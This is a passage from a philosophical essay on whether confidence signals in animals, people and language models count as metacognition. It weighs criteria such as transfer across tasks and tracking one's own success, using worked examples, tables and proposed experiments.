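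Proust denies that these feelings represent the content of other mental states. Another view is that a brain signal can represent such content without concepts. Langland-Hassan cites Nicholas Shea's 2014 paper *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* as an example. What a signal represents depends on its function, according to the theory of content behind the paper. In the learning rule for the animal that judged lines, for example, the difference between the number of pellets it received and the number it expected has the function of correcting the expectation. A positive difference arguably represents the expectation as too low.

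A signal of this kind may be extremely narrow, since each of these differences concerned a single response to a single kind of display. It also occurs in the learning models that critics have proposed as alternatives to metacognition. Langland-Hassan concludes that representing one's own states in this way can't be enough for metacognition, because then swatting a fly would also count. This is an objection to treating every metarepresentation as metacognition, and it doesn't challenge the claim that such signals are metarepresentations.

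### Confidence and a model of oneself

Fleming distinguishes the world from the self differently, by what would make a signal correct. What he calls certainty about the world and confidence in one's own answer usually match, but they can differ when someone gives an answer by accident. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that a bar is tilted clockwise, but her finger slips and she presses the button for counterclockwise. She should still be 90% sure about the bar, but her confidence in the answer she gave should fall to 10%.

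The brain responds to such slips. Fleming describes a change in electrical activity at the scalp that peaks about 100 milliseconds after a mistaken response, before the person receives any feedback. An estimate of the display's difficulty would not produce this change, because the display is the same whichever button the person presses. The signal therefore concerns something the subject did, although Carruthers and Williams could still say that it is about an action and not about a thought.

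Fleming also thinks that people's confidence draws on a model of themselves, a set of often unconscious beliefs about what affects their performance. He reviews an experiment in which participants received false feedback about how their scores compared with other people's. This changed their confidence but not their accuracy or speed. The feedback contained no information about the displays they were judging, so the effect is hard to explain if confidence reflects only how difficult each display looks. The feedback might also have changed participants' moods, which can affect confidence.

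People don't always keep their model of themselves separate from their models of others. In another experiment that Fleming describes, participants tracked their own performance and someone else's, and the other person's results sometimes affected their opinion of themselves. This happened more when researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt an area in the medial prefrontal cortex.

A self-model need not be general. It may contain beliefs as narrow as "I'm bad at recognizing faces". Fleming also allows for confidence that stays within one pathway from perception to movement, and suggests that this kind of confidence may underlie unconscious forms of metacognition.

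### General signals and self-directed signals

There seem to be examples of all four combinations of generality and self-directedness. If so, they are different properties, and neither implies the other.

| | About the subject's own success | About something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Works across tasks** | A student's estimate of whether she will get a question right, in any subject | An estimate of how many people would get a question right, in any subject |
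| **Works in one task** | A typist's detection of her own slips | The rule "opt out if the longest line is less than 5 mm longer than the others" |

People who propose the criterion usually have in mind the student and the rule about lines. The student's estimate would transfer and the rule would not, so a transfer test gives the expected result for both.

A general estimate of question difficulty can transfer across tasks without being about the self. An exam board might have a program that estimates what share of candidates will answer any given question correctly. A student who uses these estimates to decide which questions to skip will skip sensibly in chemistry and history, and also in geography the first time she takes it, provided she finds roughly the same questions hard as other candidates do. The program uses no information about her. If it were inside her head, it would pass every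 transfer test, but its estimates would still be about candidates in general.

A signal can be self-directed without transferring to other tasks. Proust mentions that expert typists correct their errors unconsciously. Suppose one typist's error-monitoring process slows her fingers after she hits a wrong key, but not when a computer program puts a wrong letter on the screen. The process responds to what she did, not to how the text looks, but it can't detect whether she has played a wrong note on the piano or forgotten a name.

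On the constitutive reading, the typist's monitor isn't metacognition, because it works in only one task. A defender of that reading could require a signal to be both general and self-directed. This would also exclude the exam board's program, but a transfer test could then establish only the first requirement. The defender would also need a reason to exclude the typist's monitor other than its narrowness. The defender might say that it is too automatic, but a general monitor could be automatic too.

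### Two agents with opposite strengths

A hypothetical example illustrates how a signal about shared difficulty differs from one about a subject's own success. Agents A and B each answer 100 questions about numbers and 100 about faces. A is better with numbers, and B is better with faces.

| Items | A succeeds | B succeeds | Signal for average difficulty | Signal for A's own success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
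| Numbers | 90% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Faces | 60% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The average-difficulty signal is always 0.75, because the two agents together succeed on 75% of each kind of item. It is perfectly calibrated for both, since each agent answers 150 of the 200 questions correctly. But it has the same value whether an agent is right or wrong, so its AUC is 0.50.

The signal for A's own success does better. Of A's 150 right answers, 90 are about numbers (60%). Of its 50 wrong answers, 40 are about faces (80%). A randomly chosen right answer therefore has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48. The two signals are equal with a probability of 0.44, and ties count as half, which gives

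AUC = 0.48 + 0.44 / 2 = 0.70

The difference matters when the agents can opt out. If a right answer earns ten pellets and opting out earns seven, answering is better when the chance of success is above 70%. With the signal for average difficulty, A answers everything and earns 1,500 pellets on average. With the signal for its own success, A answers the questions about numbers, opts out of those about faces, and earns 1,600 on average. If A used a signal for B's success, it would opt out of the questions about numbers, answer those about faces, and earn only 1,300 on average.

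The example leaves out questions that are hard for both agents. With these included, the signal for average difficulty also partly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and an agent that used it could pass a transfer test. The language models that mostly agreed about which questions they could answer may have been in this position. Testing subjects on items where their strengths differ therefore improves on an ordinary transfer test.

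However, the example doesn't answer Perner, because it shows whose success a signal tracks but not whether the signal represents the subject. When Perner says that an animal judges a trial to be difficult, he may mean difficult for that animal rather than for most animals, just as a room may seem hot to someone with a fever and cool to everyone else. A's signal would then mean that questions about faces are difficult, by a standard set by A's own experience. That would produce an AUC of 0.70 and 1,600 pellets, and the judgement could still be about the questions rather than about A.

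### Other possible criteria

One alternative to transfer is to require that a signal track the subject's own success where it differs from that of other subjects. This excludes the exam board's program but not a simple record of past results, a public cue from which A would soon learn that it does well with numbers. A might therefore meet the requirement without monitoring any of its answers. The requirement is also awkward as a definition. If every other agent happened to have the same strengths as A, A's success would no longer differ from theirs, but it would be strange if A's signal then stopped being about A.

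A stricter criterion would require the signal to change when the subject's ability changes but the stimulus stays the same. A record of past results would fail at first, because it would need several new results to reflect the change. Templer and Hampton came close to testing this when they varied how well monkeys could remember the same kind of location. Fleming describes an experiment in which monkeys saw equally clear displays of moving dots, and activity in their parietal cortex predicted when they would opt out. But he classes this activity as being about the world, because it reflects how strongly the evidence favours one answer. When a subject's perception gets worse, the display may simply seem less clear to it.

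A novelist commenting on Proust's essay raises the same problem about darkness. When he checks on his daughter at night, he slows down or turns on the hall light. He can tell from the darkness that he can't see well, but he experiences the darkness as a feature of the hallway. He doubts that any evidence could decide whether such an experience is about the quality of one's vision or of the light. Proust replies that darkness is not itself metacognitive, although an evaluation of how well one can see in it would be. She is also more optimistic about the evidence, arguing that brains must have some way to tell the two apart, since otherwise they could never determine whether to revise their confidence or infer that the world had changed.

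The last candidate is causal dependence, the condition that changes in the subject's memory cause changes in the signal. This condition is too weak, because ignorance can make an animal look for information without the animal representing its ignorance. It is also too strong, because people who are more confident about remembering words in large print are judging their own memory, even though the size of the print has affected their judgement and not their memory.

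The table applies these criteria to several signals. It assumes that the belief in the last row is true and came from what a teacher once said.

| Signal | Works across tasks | Tracks own success where others' differs | Responds at once to a change in ability | Depends on the subject's state during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of average difficulty | Yes | No | No | No |
| Record of one's past results | Yes, after some trials of each task | Yes | No | No |
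| Conflict between possible answers | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Typist's detection of her own slips | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The belief "I'm bad at recognizing faces" | No | Yes | No | No |

The belief in the last row is the only entry that is undoubtedly about the self, yet it meets only one of the four criteria. Conflict between answers meets the most, although it is one of the cues critics have used to explain opting out without appealing to self-evaluation. The criteria help identify what information a signal carries and where it comes from, but they don't establish what the signal represents.

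A more direct test would be whether a subject can tell its own failings from a problem in the world. Fleming describes an experiment in which people had to decide whether to change strategy after making errors. They took into account how accurate they expected to be, in effect blaming the task at some point instead of themselves. He reports that in monkeys, neurons in the medial frontal cortex combine information from earlier trials and drive a similar decision. This comes closer to what Perner asks for, because the same error leads to different behaviour depending on its apparent cause. But an animal might behave this way by noticing that an unrewarded answer is more surprising when the display was clear.

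To rule this out, experimenters could make the display look equally blurry whether the fault is in the screen or in a lens in front of the animal's eyes. The animal could press one button to replace the screen and another to clean the lens. It could work out which was probably at fault by looking at other things, since a dirty lens would blur those too. Similarly, a person who finds that newspapers, street signs and clocks have all become hard to read will suspect her eyes.

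Generality is relevant to the self when a subject can compare how well it is doing across several tasks, because the comparison gives it evidence about whether a problem lies in itself or in one of the tasks. A common signal makes this comparison possible but doesn't guarantee that the subject will make it. Two programs that share a 0.7 cut-off for emails and photographs express confidence in the same format, but neither uses this to find out which part of the system is at fault.
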